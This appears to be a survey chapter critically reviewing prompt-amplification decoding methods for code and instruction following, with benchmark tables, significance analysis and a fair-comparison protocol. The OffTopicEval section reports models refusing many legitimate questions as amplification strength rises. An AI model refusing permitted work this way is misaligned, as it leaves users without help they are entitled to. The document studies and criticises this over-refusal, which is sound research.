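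ℓ + γ_D(ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E(ℓ − ℓ_E)

Each γ here is a strength in the same sense as α. Lee and colleagues chose 1.0 for the directive and 0.5 for the passage based on 200 development examples per task, and used these values for all models.

The passage and the directive are treated separately because their effects differ greatly in size. Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, changing the passage lowered the log probability of the model's answer by a median of 22 times as much as changing the directive did. Context-aware decoding uses a reference prompt that omits both, so it amplifies almost only the passage. The directive mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory. When the passage agreed with the model's memory, the directive's median effect fell by 59% and the passage's by 31%. A strong weight on the directive therefore changes the output mainly in cases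 of conflict and has little effect elsewhere.

| Method | Change on passages that contradict the model's memory | Change on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding (one reference without passage or directive) | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| Changed passage only | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Changed directive only | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Both, with separate strengths | +7.2 | +0.8 |

The changes are in points relative to ordinary sampling. Of the questions about ordinary passages that sampling answered correctly, context-aware decoding got 7.1% wrong and the method with two strengths got 3.7% wrong. The two-strength method also did better than a version that used two reference prompts with the same strength for both.

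For prompts with several constraints, this suggests masking a weak constraint separately and giving it a higher strength than the rest, which requires another run of the model. However, the separate signals overlap. When Lee and colleagues changed the directive and the passage together, the log probability fell by only 0.77 times the sum of the two separate drops. Adding both signals at full strength counts the overlap twice, so strengths that work for each signal alone may be too high when the signals are combined.

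## Testing against greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling

Fang and colleagues compared IntentCoding with five other decoding methods on four sets of programming tasks. It scored higher than greedy decoding with every model on every set, but it did not beat every alternative, and many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

### The four sets of tasks

A program generates the CodeConstraints tasks by combining the four kinds of constraint: number type, collection, length and values. There are 300 tasks with two constraints, 100 with three and 100 with four. Fang and colleagues left out tasks with one constraint because all the major models solve them easily. They compared decoding methods only on the 100 four-constraint tasks.

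Each constraint is easy by itself, so a failure shows that the model could not combine them. But the tasks resemble one another. All 100 contain the same four kinds of constraint, and two tasks may differ only in the length and the kind of collection. A decoding method that finds one good pattern, such as adding numbers in a loop until the collection is long enough, can solve many of them.

*IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what programmers ask for. Six computer science graduates wrote tasks with between 2 and 15 rules each and dropped those that half of a group of strong models could already solve. The full benchmark covers eight programming languages, with every question in English and Chinese. Fang and colleagues used the English questions on Python. In one of these, the program must find the lowest cost of escaping the special characters in a string. It must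 also name its variables in a certain style, use a list comprehension, a ternary operator and a lambda expression, and take up no more than 15 lines.

Each IFEvalCode task has two checks, one for whether the program gives the right results and one for whether it follows the rules. Fang and colleagues report only the check on the rules, so a higher IFEvalCode score for IntentCoding doesn't show that its programs work. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama followed the rules in 22.9% of the Python tasks but gave correct results in only 18.1%.

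HumanEval and LiveCodeBench test only whether a program works. Their tasks contain requirements, of course, but no separate rules about style or form.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as a success | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeConstraints, four constraints | 100 | The program meets all four constraints | 256 |
| IFEvalCode, Python in English | 105 | The program follows all the rules | 512 |
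| HumanEval | 164 | The program passes the test cases | 512 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 880 | The program passes the test cases | 1,024 |

(The published statistics for IFEvalCode list 103 Python tasks, but the scores in both papers fit 105.)

### Models, settings and results

The three main models are CodeLlama (7 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion) and Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion). They date from 2023 and 2024, and all are base models, which continue a text and have not been trained as assistants.

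Ordinary beam search and IntentCoding both used a beam of four. Nucleus sampling used thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at a temperature of 0.2. AdapT, another sampling method, raises the temperature where code is hard to predict, such as at the start of a block, and lowers it elsewhere. Fang and colleagues tried a range of settings for AdapT and for SPA, which amplifies at a single strength, and reported the best result for each. They ran the sampling methods three times and averaged the results. All scores are percentages, and the nucleus column shows the range across the three thresholds.

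| Test | Model | Greedy | Beam | Nucleus | AdapT | SPA | IntentCoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeConstraints | CodeLlama | 31.0 | 18.0 | 33.7–35.7 | 31.3 | 44.0 | 53.0 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 23.0 | 28.0 | 19.3–21.0 | 20.3 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 46.0 | 35.0 | 45.3–47.0 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 65.0 |
| IFEvalCode | CodeLlama | 19.0 | 15.2 | 15.9–18.7 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 24.8 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 17.1 | 23.8 | 14.9–17.1 | 17.0 | 24.8 | 28.6 |
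| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 23.8 | 27.6 | 24.8–26.0 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 31.1 | 34.2 | 30.9–31.5 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 40.2 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 48.2 | 51.8 | 42.4–46.7 | 45.3 | 53.7 | 59.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 60.4 | 70.1 | 56.1–59.2 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | CodeLlama | 6.8 | 6.6 | 7.0–7.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 14.9 | 16.4 | 14.3–14.5 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
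| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 25.1 | 27.7 | 23.8–24.2 | 24.9 | 24.2 | 28.5 |

In Fang and colleagues' results, IntentCoding outperformed all the other methods in 10 of the 12 rows, although they write that it did so with every model and on every benchmark. Both exceptions involve Qwen2.5-Coder, the strongest of the three models. SPA beat IntentCoding on CodeConstraints by 69 to 65, and ordinary beam search beat IntentCoding on HumanEval by 70.1 to 65.2 (115 solved tasks to 107).

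The IFEvalCode scores also depend on the set-up. For the same three model families and sizes, Yang and colleagues reported scores of 22.9, 21.9 and 27.6, about four or five points above Fang and colleagues' greedy results. Yang and colleagues may have used instruction-tuned versions or different prompts. The difference is about half as large as the gain from IntentCoding.

### Points and relative gains

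The IntentCoding abstract reports gains relative to greedy decoding, which sound larger than the differences in points. The 71.0% gain on CodeConstraints is CodeLlama's rise from 31 to 53, or 22 points. The 67.3% gain on IFEvalCode is DeepSeek-Coder's rise of 11.5 points, or 12 more tasks out of 105. On LiveCodeBench, CodeLlama's relative gain of 23.5% is 1.6 points.

The same number of extra points is also a larger relative gain for a weaker model, because its starting score is lower. The results for other models on CodeConstraints show this. In these results, "IT" marks an instruction-tuned version, and the baseline is the better of greedy decoding and beam search.

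| Model | Baseline | IntentCoding | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B IT | 31 | 53 | 22 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B IT | 52 | 69 | 17 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B IT | 56 | 63 | 7 | 13% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 31 | 39 | 8 | 26% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 35 | 46 | 11 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 40 | 41 | 1 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 11 | 17 | 6 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 19 | 34 | 15 | 79% |
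| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48 | 63 | 15 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 49 | 66 | 17 | 35% |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more points than the 3-billion one, but its relative gain was less than half as large.

Every model improved, though DeepSeek-Coder 33B improved by only one task. The instruction-tuned CodeLlama has the same figures as the base model, 31 and 53, which may be a copying error, so that row deserves little weight. The baseline is the best result from beam sizes of one to four, and the paper's wording suggests that IntentCoding's figure is too. Choosing the best beam size on the test tasks makes both columns slightly too high.

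Adding instruction tuning to IntentCoding raised DeepSeek-Coder's score but slightly lowered Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's. DeepSeek-Coder's base version scored 28 with beam search and 39 with IntentCoding. Instruction tuning alone brought it to 52, and both together brought it to 69. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 65 with IntentCoding alone, 56 with instruction tuning alone and 63 with both. With IntentCoding, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama scored higher than the 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions. Fang and colleagues don't explain this, and chance may be part of the reason.

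### How much could be chance

A score based on 100 tasks is an estimate of how the method would do on all tasks of that kind. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. With n = 100, this is 5.0 points for a score of 50% and 4.6 for a score of 31%. The difference between two scores has a larger standard error, about 7 points here if one treats the two results as independent. By the usual convention, a difference is unlikely to be chance if it is at least twice its standard error.

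The table shows IntentCoding's lead on CodeConstraints in points, with the number of standard errors in brackets.

| Compared with | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | +22 (3.2) | +16 (2.5) | +19 (2.8) |
| Beam search | +35 (5.6) | +11 (1.7) | +30 (4.4) |
| Nucleus sampling, best threshold | +17 (2.5) | +18 (2.8) | +18 (2.6) |
| SPA | +9 (1.3) | +10 (1.5) | −4 (−0.6) |

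The leads over greedy decoding and nucleus sampling pass this test for all three models, and the lead over beam search passes for two of them. None of the differences from SPA passes the test.

Because all the methods attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task would be more precise. This comparison would count only the tasks that one method solved and the other did not, and test whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would be likely to produce. The published totals are not enough to run this test, but they limit its possible results. With Qwen2.5-Coder, SPA solved four more tasks than IntentCoding. This lead would not be statistically significant even if SPA solved every task that IntentCoding solved, because four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. With CodeLlama, IntentCoding's lead of nine tasks would be significant only if SPA solved no more than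 four tasks that IntentCoding missed.

The margins that Fang and colleagues print beside the sampling results, such as ±1.2, show how much the score changed when the same method drew new random tokens on the same 100 tasks. They don't include the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 100 tasks.

On the other three tests, most gains over greedy decoding are smaller than two standard errors. Only DeepSeek-Coder's gains reach about two standard errors, with 2.0 on IFEvalCode and 2.1 on HumanEval. LiveCodeBench has many more tasks, but its gains are only 1.6 to 3.4 points, or 1.3 to 1.6 standard errors.

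The results are stronger evidence together than most of them are individually. IntentCoding beat greedy decoding in all 12 rows. If the method made no difference and the rows were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. The rows are not fully independent, because the three models attempted the same tasks, but chance is still a poor explanation. IntentCoding also scored higher than SPA in 11 rows, which suggests the full method has a real advantage. The wider beam may explain some of that advantage, since SPA normally runs without one.

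More tasks would settle the comparison on CodeConstraints, and a program can easily generate them. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the standard error of a score would fall from 5 points to 1.6. But the tasks are so similar that even a precise score would be weak evidence of how well a method follows other kinds of constraint.

### Nucleus sampling that was almost greedy

The low temperature of 0.2 brought nucleus sampling very close to greedy decoding. In the main-course example, it raises the probability of "chicken" from 0.46 to 0.876 and lowers that of "beef" from 0.31 to 0.119 and that of the two meatless dishes combined to less than 0.01. With a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8, only "chicken" remains, so sampling and greedy decoding give the same word. With a threshold of 0.9, "beef" also remains and is chosen 12% of the time. "Lentil", which that threshold allowed at a temperature of 1, is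 excluded.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 differs from greedy decoding mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. If only two tokens have any real chance, a nucleus threshold of 0.7 keeps the less likely one only if the other is less than 1.18 times as probable before the temperature is applied. With a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 1.55 times. The scores are consistent with this, as nucleus and greedy results differ by at most 5 points on CodeConstraints and at most 1.3 on LiveCodeBench. IntentCoding's lead over nucleus sampling is therefore largely the same finding as its lead over greedy decoding.

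The setting was fair to sampling when each method had only one attempt. Shi and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.1 or 0.2 often worked best for tasks with a narrow range of right answers. In their tests with the base Llama 2 7B model, nucleus sampling without a lowered temperature solved 9.2% of HumanEval tasks, while greedy decoding solved 12.8%.

A low temperature removes the main advantage of sampling, which is that it can produce many different attempts. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Shi and colleagues drew 20 solutions from Llama 2 7B Chat and took the most common answer. The best sampling method reached 37.8% accuracy this way, while the best method without randomness reached 28.8%. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 increased accuracy with 20 samples from 34.0% to 36.9%. The IntentCoding comparison includes no method that draws several programs and selects one.

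### Why beam search helped on one test and hurt on another

On HumanEval, beam search raised all three models' scores, by 3.1, 3.6 and 9.7 points. On CodeConstraints, it lowered CodeLlama's score by 13 points and Qwen2.5-Coder's by 11, but raised DeepSeek-Coder's by 5. Only CodeLlama's change exceeds two standard errors, but the contrast with HumanEval is large enough to need an explanation.

Searching for more probable texts helps when the most probable program is also the right one, as it often is for the familiar functions in HumanEval. Some HumanEval solutions may also have been in the models' training data, which would make them even more probable. But training on the solutions can't be the whole explanation, because beam search also gained 1.5 points with DeepSeek-Coder and 2.6 with Qwen2.5-Coder on LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new problems to avoid testing models on ones they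 have trained on.

The instructions in CodeConstraints include requirements that are unusual in ordinary code. The earlier example asked for a set of exactly 99 integers, which is less common than a set of 100, and beam search wrote a short, conventional program that returns 100. A wider search is more likely to find such a program and rank it first. IntentCoding uses the same beam, but amplifying the instruction changes which programs are probable.

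Broader studies also show that the benefit depends on the task. Shi and colleagues found that a wider search helped the base version of Llama 2 7B with code, arithmetic and three of four translation directions. It made summaries worse, lowering their overlap with reference summaries from 27.2 to 21.9 on one collection and from 23.4 to 20.7 on another. The chat version repeated itself much less under beam search in open-ended writing, and beam search slightly improved its summaries. Part of the problem therefore seems to come from using base models, which Fang and colleagues used in their main comparison.

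*Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma, 2024) tested beam sizes from two to eight with two versions of Llama 3 8B. Compared with greedy decoding, a beam of two brought the models' replies 3.8% closer to human conversation, while a beam of four gained 1.4%, a beam of six lost 2.3% and a beam of eight gained 0.2%. These figures measure resemblance to human conversation, not compliance with instructions, but they are another case where a wider search was not better.

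Beam search may also have done badly on CodeConstraints because it failed to stop. Its outputs averaged 254 to 255 tokens for all three models, just under the limit of 256, so almost all of them must have continued until the limit cut them off. Greedy decoding averaged 172 to 193 tokens, and IntentCoding with a beam of four averaged 146 to 236. In the task with 99 integers, beam search went on to write unrelated test code. If the limit falls in the middle of a statement, Python can't run the file, even if the function itself is right.

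This explanation is an inference, and there are three reasons to be cautious about it. The token counts are maximums for each task, so a count may come from a text in the beam that the search did not return. Beam search also solved between 18% and 35% of the tasks, so running on didn't always cause a failure. The program with 100 integers would have been wrong wherever it stopped.

One possible cause is how software ranks the texts in a beam. The sum of log-probabilities favours short texts, so many programs divide it by the number of tokens. Suppose a correct function has 40 tokens and a total of −12, or −0.30 per token. Adding 60 tokens of routine test code that nobody requested, at −0.05 each, lowers the total to −15 but raises the average to −0.15, so the longer text ranks higher even though it is less probable. Fang and colleagues don't specify which ranking their beam search used.

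A decoding method can score badly because it fails to end its answers, even if it chooses words well. Shi and colleagues found that DoLa, which contrasts a model's layers, did not end its answers properly with Llama 2 7B Chat. In a test of general instruction following, evaluators preferred DoLa's answers to a reference model's 55% of the time, compared with 76% for greedy decoding.

### What SPA gained, and under what conditions

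In Tian and Zhang's main results, SPA raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved by an average of 7.4 percentage points across six models. The largest gain was 12.9 points, for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. In these tests, SPA was used only when the program generated without it had failed the test cases, and the gains are smaller when SPA runs all the time.

This gives SPA a second attempt that the baseline does not get, and the score can't fall. Even random sampling would appear to help, since some second attempts would succeed. Tian and Zhang also ran SPA on every task, without looking at test results. The table compares the average gains in points across the six models.

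| Benchmark | SPA only after a failed test | SPA always on |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +7.4 | +4.7 |
| HumanEval+, with more test cases | +6.0 | +3.9 |
| MBPP | +4.7 | +2.9 |
| MBPP+, with more test cases | +3.9 | +2.8 |
| BigCodeBench | +1.6 | +0.9 |

If both runs used the same strengths, the gap between the columns is the share of tasks where SPA broke a correct program. On HumanEval, it fixed 7.4% of programs and broke 2.7%.

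Some conclusions look weaker with SPA always on. With a rerun after failures, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 88.5% on HumanEval, compared with 81.7% for the 33-billion-parameter version under ordinary decoding. Without the rerun it scored 83.2%, and its lead of 1.5 points is within the margin of error. Tian and Zhang also report a gain of 7.7 points for SPA and 4.2 for Self-Debugging, in which the model reads the errors from failed tests and corrects its program. With SPA always on, the gain is 4.7 points, about the same as for Self-Debugging, which has the advantage of using test results.

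The always-on version also solved fewer tasks for some models when results were grouped by prompt length. Tian and Zhang divided HumanEval into three equal parts, and SPA's average gain was 1.1 points on short prompts, 3.2 on medium ones and 11.7 on long ones. They take this as evidence that SPA counteracts attention dilution, although models also fail more often on long prompts, which leaves more room for improvement. On short prompts, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and StarCoder2 each lost 1.8 points, and on medium prompts DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 3.6. With about 55 tasks in each part, these losses amount to one or two tasks. The figures also need some caution because, for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the three parts imply an overall gain of about 13 points, while the always-on results for the whole benchmark show 3.1.

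SPA also improved programs in four languages other than Python, with average gains ranging from 3.7 points for C++ to 6.5 for JavaScript. Some of these figures may have come from the wrong model, because StarCoder2's baseline scores in all four languages are identical to CodeLlama's, even though StarCoder2 solved twice as many tasks in Python. Outside programming, the gains with Llama 3.1 8B were mostly small. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by 3.1 points, and accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by 1.1. Scores on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions hardly changed, which Tian and Zhang suggest is because short answers leave little time for attention to drift from the prompt.

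Fang and colleagues' own runs of SPA are a partial replication. On HumanEval, SPA gained 6.1, 5.5 and 3.6 points over greedy decoding, close to the always-on average. On LiveCodeBench, it gained 0.7 points with DeepSeek-Coder but lost 0.5 with CodeLlama and 0.9 with Qwen2.5-Coder. These losses are surprising because SPA was reported at its best setting, and at ω = 1 it is the same as greedy decoding. A search that included ω = 1 on the same tasks could not have done worse than greedy decoding, so the search must have left out that value or used other tasks.

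### A protocol for a fair comparison

None of these experiments gives every method the same computing budget, tuning and information. Anyone testing amplification on their own tasks can equalize these by taking six precautions.

1. Match the computation. IntentCoding with a beam of four processes eight texts at every step, four with the full prompt and four with the masked one. Ordinary beam search with a beam of four processes four, SPA two and greedy decoding one. A fair opponent for IntentCoding is therefore an ordinary beam of eight or a set of eight sampled programs. To find out whether several strengths are better than one, compare IntentCoding and SPA with the same mask and the same beam size.

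2. Tune every method equally, and on tasks that are not in the test. This includes the beam size, the temperature and the nucleus threshold as well as the strength. Tuning can matter a great deal. When Shi and colleagues used one setting for all tasks instead of the best setting for each, temperature sampling with Llama 2 7B lost 11.6% of its relative performance, and contrastive decoding lost 9.4%. A tuned method can beat an untuned one for that reason alone.

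3. Use the same stopping rule. Set a limit well above the length of a normal answer and, for code, cut every output at the end of the requested function. Rank the texts in a beam by the same formula, and report how many outputs reached the limit. If beam search improves greatly once its outputs are cut, its earlier score mainly reflected a failure to stop.

4. Give every method the same information. If one method may look at test results and try again, let ordinary decoding try again too, for example with a random sample. Keep the tests that determine the final score separate from those that a method may consult.

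5. Save the result of every task and compare the methods in pairs. Suppose that two methods disagree on 20 tasks, with one ahead on 15 and the other on 5. A split at least that uneven has a probability of about 4% under pure chance. If they disagree on a fifth of all tasks, it takes about 600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Report the difference in points, with its margin of error, before any relative gain.

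6. Include a baseline that generates several ordinary answers and keeps one that passes a check. CodeConstraints is well suited to this, because a short program can check all four constraints without knowing the right answer. Tian and Zhang's results give an idea of how strong such a baseline could be. CodeLlama solved 33.6% of HumanEval tasks with one ordinary answer and 40.5% with SPA always on. With ten ordinary candidates from beam search, at least one was right in 58.0% of the tasks. That is the most that a perfect check could achieve, and it takes more computation than SPA. It is also far below the 98% that ten independent attempts would reach, so the baseline needs a real test and not just a calculation. With SPA, ten candidates contained a right one in 64.7% of the tasks, so amplification may also be useful for producing the candidates.

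## Finding out what stronger compliance costs in quality

Even a fair comparison of decoding methods can reward the wrong thing if it counts only compliance. For example, an assistant that refuses every question never breaks a rule against off-topic answers, but it is useless. The most useful evidence on how stronger compliance affects quality comes from a study Dong and colleagues released in January 2026. They ran five open models at strengths of 0, 1 and 2 on five tests, which covered checkable instructions, refusing off-topic questions, adopting opinions, playing strong and weak students, and writing at a given reading level. A strength of 1 usually made the models follow their instructions more closely, but a strength of 2 often did more harm than good.

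### Strict and loose scores on IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one such instruction.

The strict score applies the check to the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can be too harsh. If an e-mail has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make the check fail. Under the loose score, an answer passes if any of eight versions of it passes. These are the original answer and the versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The loose score can be too lenient, since an answer that exceeds a word limit may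 pass once its first line is removed, so Zhou and colleagues use it only as a supplement.

Compliance can also be scored by prompt or by instruction. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the model follows every instruction, while the instruction-level score is the share of all instructions it follows. In 2023, GPT-4 had a strict score of 76.9% by prompt and 83.6% by instruction.

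Dong and colleagues confuse the two distinctions. They describe strict accuracy as satisfying all constraints at once and loose accuracy as giving partial credit, which is really the difference between the prompt level and the instruction level. Their figures show what they measured. IFEval contains 834 individual instructions, and every score for Llama and the two smaller Qwen models is a whole number of instructions out of 834. Llama's 71.8%, for example, is 599 of them. (Olmo's scores fit a total of 318, so it probably took only part of the test.)

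| Model | Strict, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Loose, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 | 74.0 | 82.1 | 78.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 75.2 |

Compliance rises at a strength of 1 and falls at 2 in all five models, but the amounts differ a lot. At a strength of 1, Llama followed 71 more instructions, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen followed only 10 more. Without Llama, the average strict gain shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.7. Each of the four smaller gains is within one standard error if the two runs are treated as independent, though it is some evidence of an effect that all four are positive.

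Comparing strict and loose scores can show what went wrong. At a strength of 2, the smallest Qwen model lost 3.5 points on the strict score but only 0.4 on the loose one, so most of its extra failures must have come from formatting marks or an added first or last line, which a program could strip. The 14-billion-parameter version lost 5.9 points on the strict score and 7.7 on the loose one, so stripping these would not have helped it.

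### Refusing the wrong questions

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can stick to one job. They wrote system prompts for 21 restricted assistants, including ones for banking and medical appointments. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, gives a standard reply for everything else and shows examples. The assistants receive three kinds of question. Legitimate questions are ones that three people agreed fall within the job. Direct off-topic questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Disguised off-topic questions are exam questions that another model has rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job, without changing what is being asked.

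The overall score is the harmonic mean

2AR/(A + R)

where A is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant accepts and R is its refusal rate, averaged over direct and disguised off-topic questions. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an assistant that accepts everything scores zero, as does one that refuses everything.

Some models do very poorly on this test with ordinary decoding. Lei and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99.5% of legitimate questions but refused only 25.5% of direct off-topic ones and 1.6% of disguised ones. Not all models share this weakness. The best commercial models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, already scored about 97 overall.

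Dong and colleagues used a sample of the questions and took the default system prompt as the reference.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Direct off-topic questions refused, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 36.5 | 25.1 | 65.5 | 76.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88.8 | 83.8 | 75.0 | 33.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90.4 | 79.9 | 73.1 | 51.9 | 61.3 | 78.6 |
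| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 50.3 | 75.5 | 77.2 |

Refusals of off-topic questions rose with every increase in strength. Refusals of legitimate questions also rose at both steps in all five models, according to the paper's table, although its text says that acceptance of these questions "remains stable or even increases". Refusals of disguised questions rose in every model too, by 16 to 29 points between strengths of 0 and 2.

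This is over-refusal. With the default reference, amplification probably also enlarges the system prompt's general caution, even on questions that the assistant should answer.

### Contrasting with an explicit negative prompt

To remedy this, Dong and colleagues tested using the negative prompt, which describes an overly helpful assistant, as the reference instead. The table compares the two references for Llama. The last column gives the share of all questions that the assistant would handle correctly if one in ten were off-topic and undisguised.

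| Reference prompt | Strength | Legitimate accepted | Direct off-topic refused | Disguised refused | Overall score | Handled correctly in a 90:10 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 0 | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 90.8 |
| Default | 1 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 | 49.9 | 71.3 |
| Default | 2 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Negative | 1 | 98.2 | 44.1 | 3.1 | 38.0 | 92.8 |
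| Negative | 2 | 97.1 | 55.3 | 3.5 | 45.2 | 92.9 |
| Negative | 3 | 96.2 | 62.8 | 4.8 | 50.1 | 92.8 |

With the negative prompt at a strength of 3, Llama refused 63% of direct off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. The paper's abstract reports this result as a 45-point rise in refusals. With the default reference at a strength of 2, Llama refused more of the off-topic questions, but it also refused more than half of the legitimate ones.

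The overall score doesn't reflect this difference. Three of the settings in the table score between 49 and 50, yet they would handle 48%, 71% and 93% of the questions in the mix correctly. With the default reference and a strength of 1, Llama does better than under ordinary decoding only if more than about 38% of the questions are off-topic. Few real assistants get that many off-topic questions, although one wrong answer to such a question may harm the operator more than several needless refusals.

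The negative prompt can weaken compliance. It raised refusals of disguised questions by only 3.5 points in Llama and lowered them in the other four models, by up to 10 points, although Dong and colleagues write that its advantage is especially clear on these questions. A disguised question may look legitimate under either prompt, leaving little difference between the two runs to amplify. For the smallest Qwen model, acceptance of legitimate questions rose from 53% to 78%, but refusals of direct off-topic questions fell from 66% to 53%. This helps a model that refused too much, but it doesn't make the model follow the rule more closely.

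Rewording a prompt can also cause over-refusal. Lei and colleagues appended a sentence to each question telling the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond appropriately. Llama 3.3 70B then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But the same sentence reduced Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of legitimate questions from 74% to 37%. Any method that gives a system prompt more weight therefore needs to be checked for refusals of legitimate questions.

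### Lost skill and overshooting

A model playing a weak student could score low because it plays the part well or because amplification has damaged its arithmetic. Dong and colleagues also had the models play highly proficient students, which makes it possible to tell the two apart. Playing a proficient student well requires correct answers, so any decline in those scores means that amplification has damaged the model's arithmetic.

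| Model | Proficient student, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Weak student, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 |

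At a strength of 1, the proficient student lost 2.3 points on average, mostly because of Llama. At a strength of 2, the average loss was 12.5 points, and Llama's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 65.5%. The paper calls this loss a "steering tax". It also affects how to read the right half of the table, where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost 80 points as a weak student and 17 as a proficient one, so perhaps a fifth of the apparent role-play was just worse arithmetic.

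A likely cause is that the instruction makes little difference when the model is writing numbers. Both prompts should lead to the same digit, so any difference between the two runs is mostly noise. A strength of 2 doubles that noise, and one wrong digit can make the whole solution wrong. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by amplifying only the words around the calculations.

Amplification can also overshoot, as the reading-level test shows. The models wrote essays as people of different ages, and a formula based on sentence length and syllables gave each text a US school grade. For a six-year-old, with a target of grade 2, all five models wrote text that was much too hard, and amplification brought them closer to the target. But with one of the two prompts for an 18-year-old, four of the models were already within a grade of the target, grade 12, without amplification. At a strength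 of 2, their texts were 1.6 to 3.6 grades too simple. The smallest Qwen model dropped from grade 12.1 to 8.4.

Amplification pushes the text further in whatever direction the instruction moved it, even when the ordinary answer was already right. The average error on this test still dropped because ordinary answers more often fell short. A developer who looks only at the average would not notice that the answers to some prompts got worse.

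### Abstaining too often

*Lost in Contrast* examined an instruction to abstain when the model cannot answer a question about a photo. In one variant, the run with the original photo contained this instruction, while the run that the method subtracts had neither the instruction nor a clear photo. At a strength of α, this multiplies the instruction's effect on the score by 1 + α, as in amplification.

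With this variant, LLaVA-Mistral abstained on about three quarters of 2,424 questions about food. The researchers had determined beforehand that it should abstain on 949 of them, because its first choice was wrong and it had failed to name the right dish in ten separate attempts. Even if it abstained on all 949, nearly half of its abstentions were unwarranted.

The study's remedy, a third run that lets the method amplify only the photo's effect, doesn't fully remove the conflict. One version of it raised LLaVA-Mistral's combined score, which counts correct answers and warranted abstentions equally, to 43.9%, from 34.9% for the same contrast without the abstention instruction. But the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 34.9% to 13.6%.

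A combined score of this kind can also reward a model for abstaining on every question. InternVL3.5 would have scored 44.4% by abstaining on every food question, but scored 29.4% with the best decoding method. The paper reports this and recommends reading the combined score together with the share of correct answers and the share of abstentions that were warranted.

### Instructions that name a forbidden word

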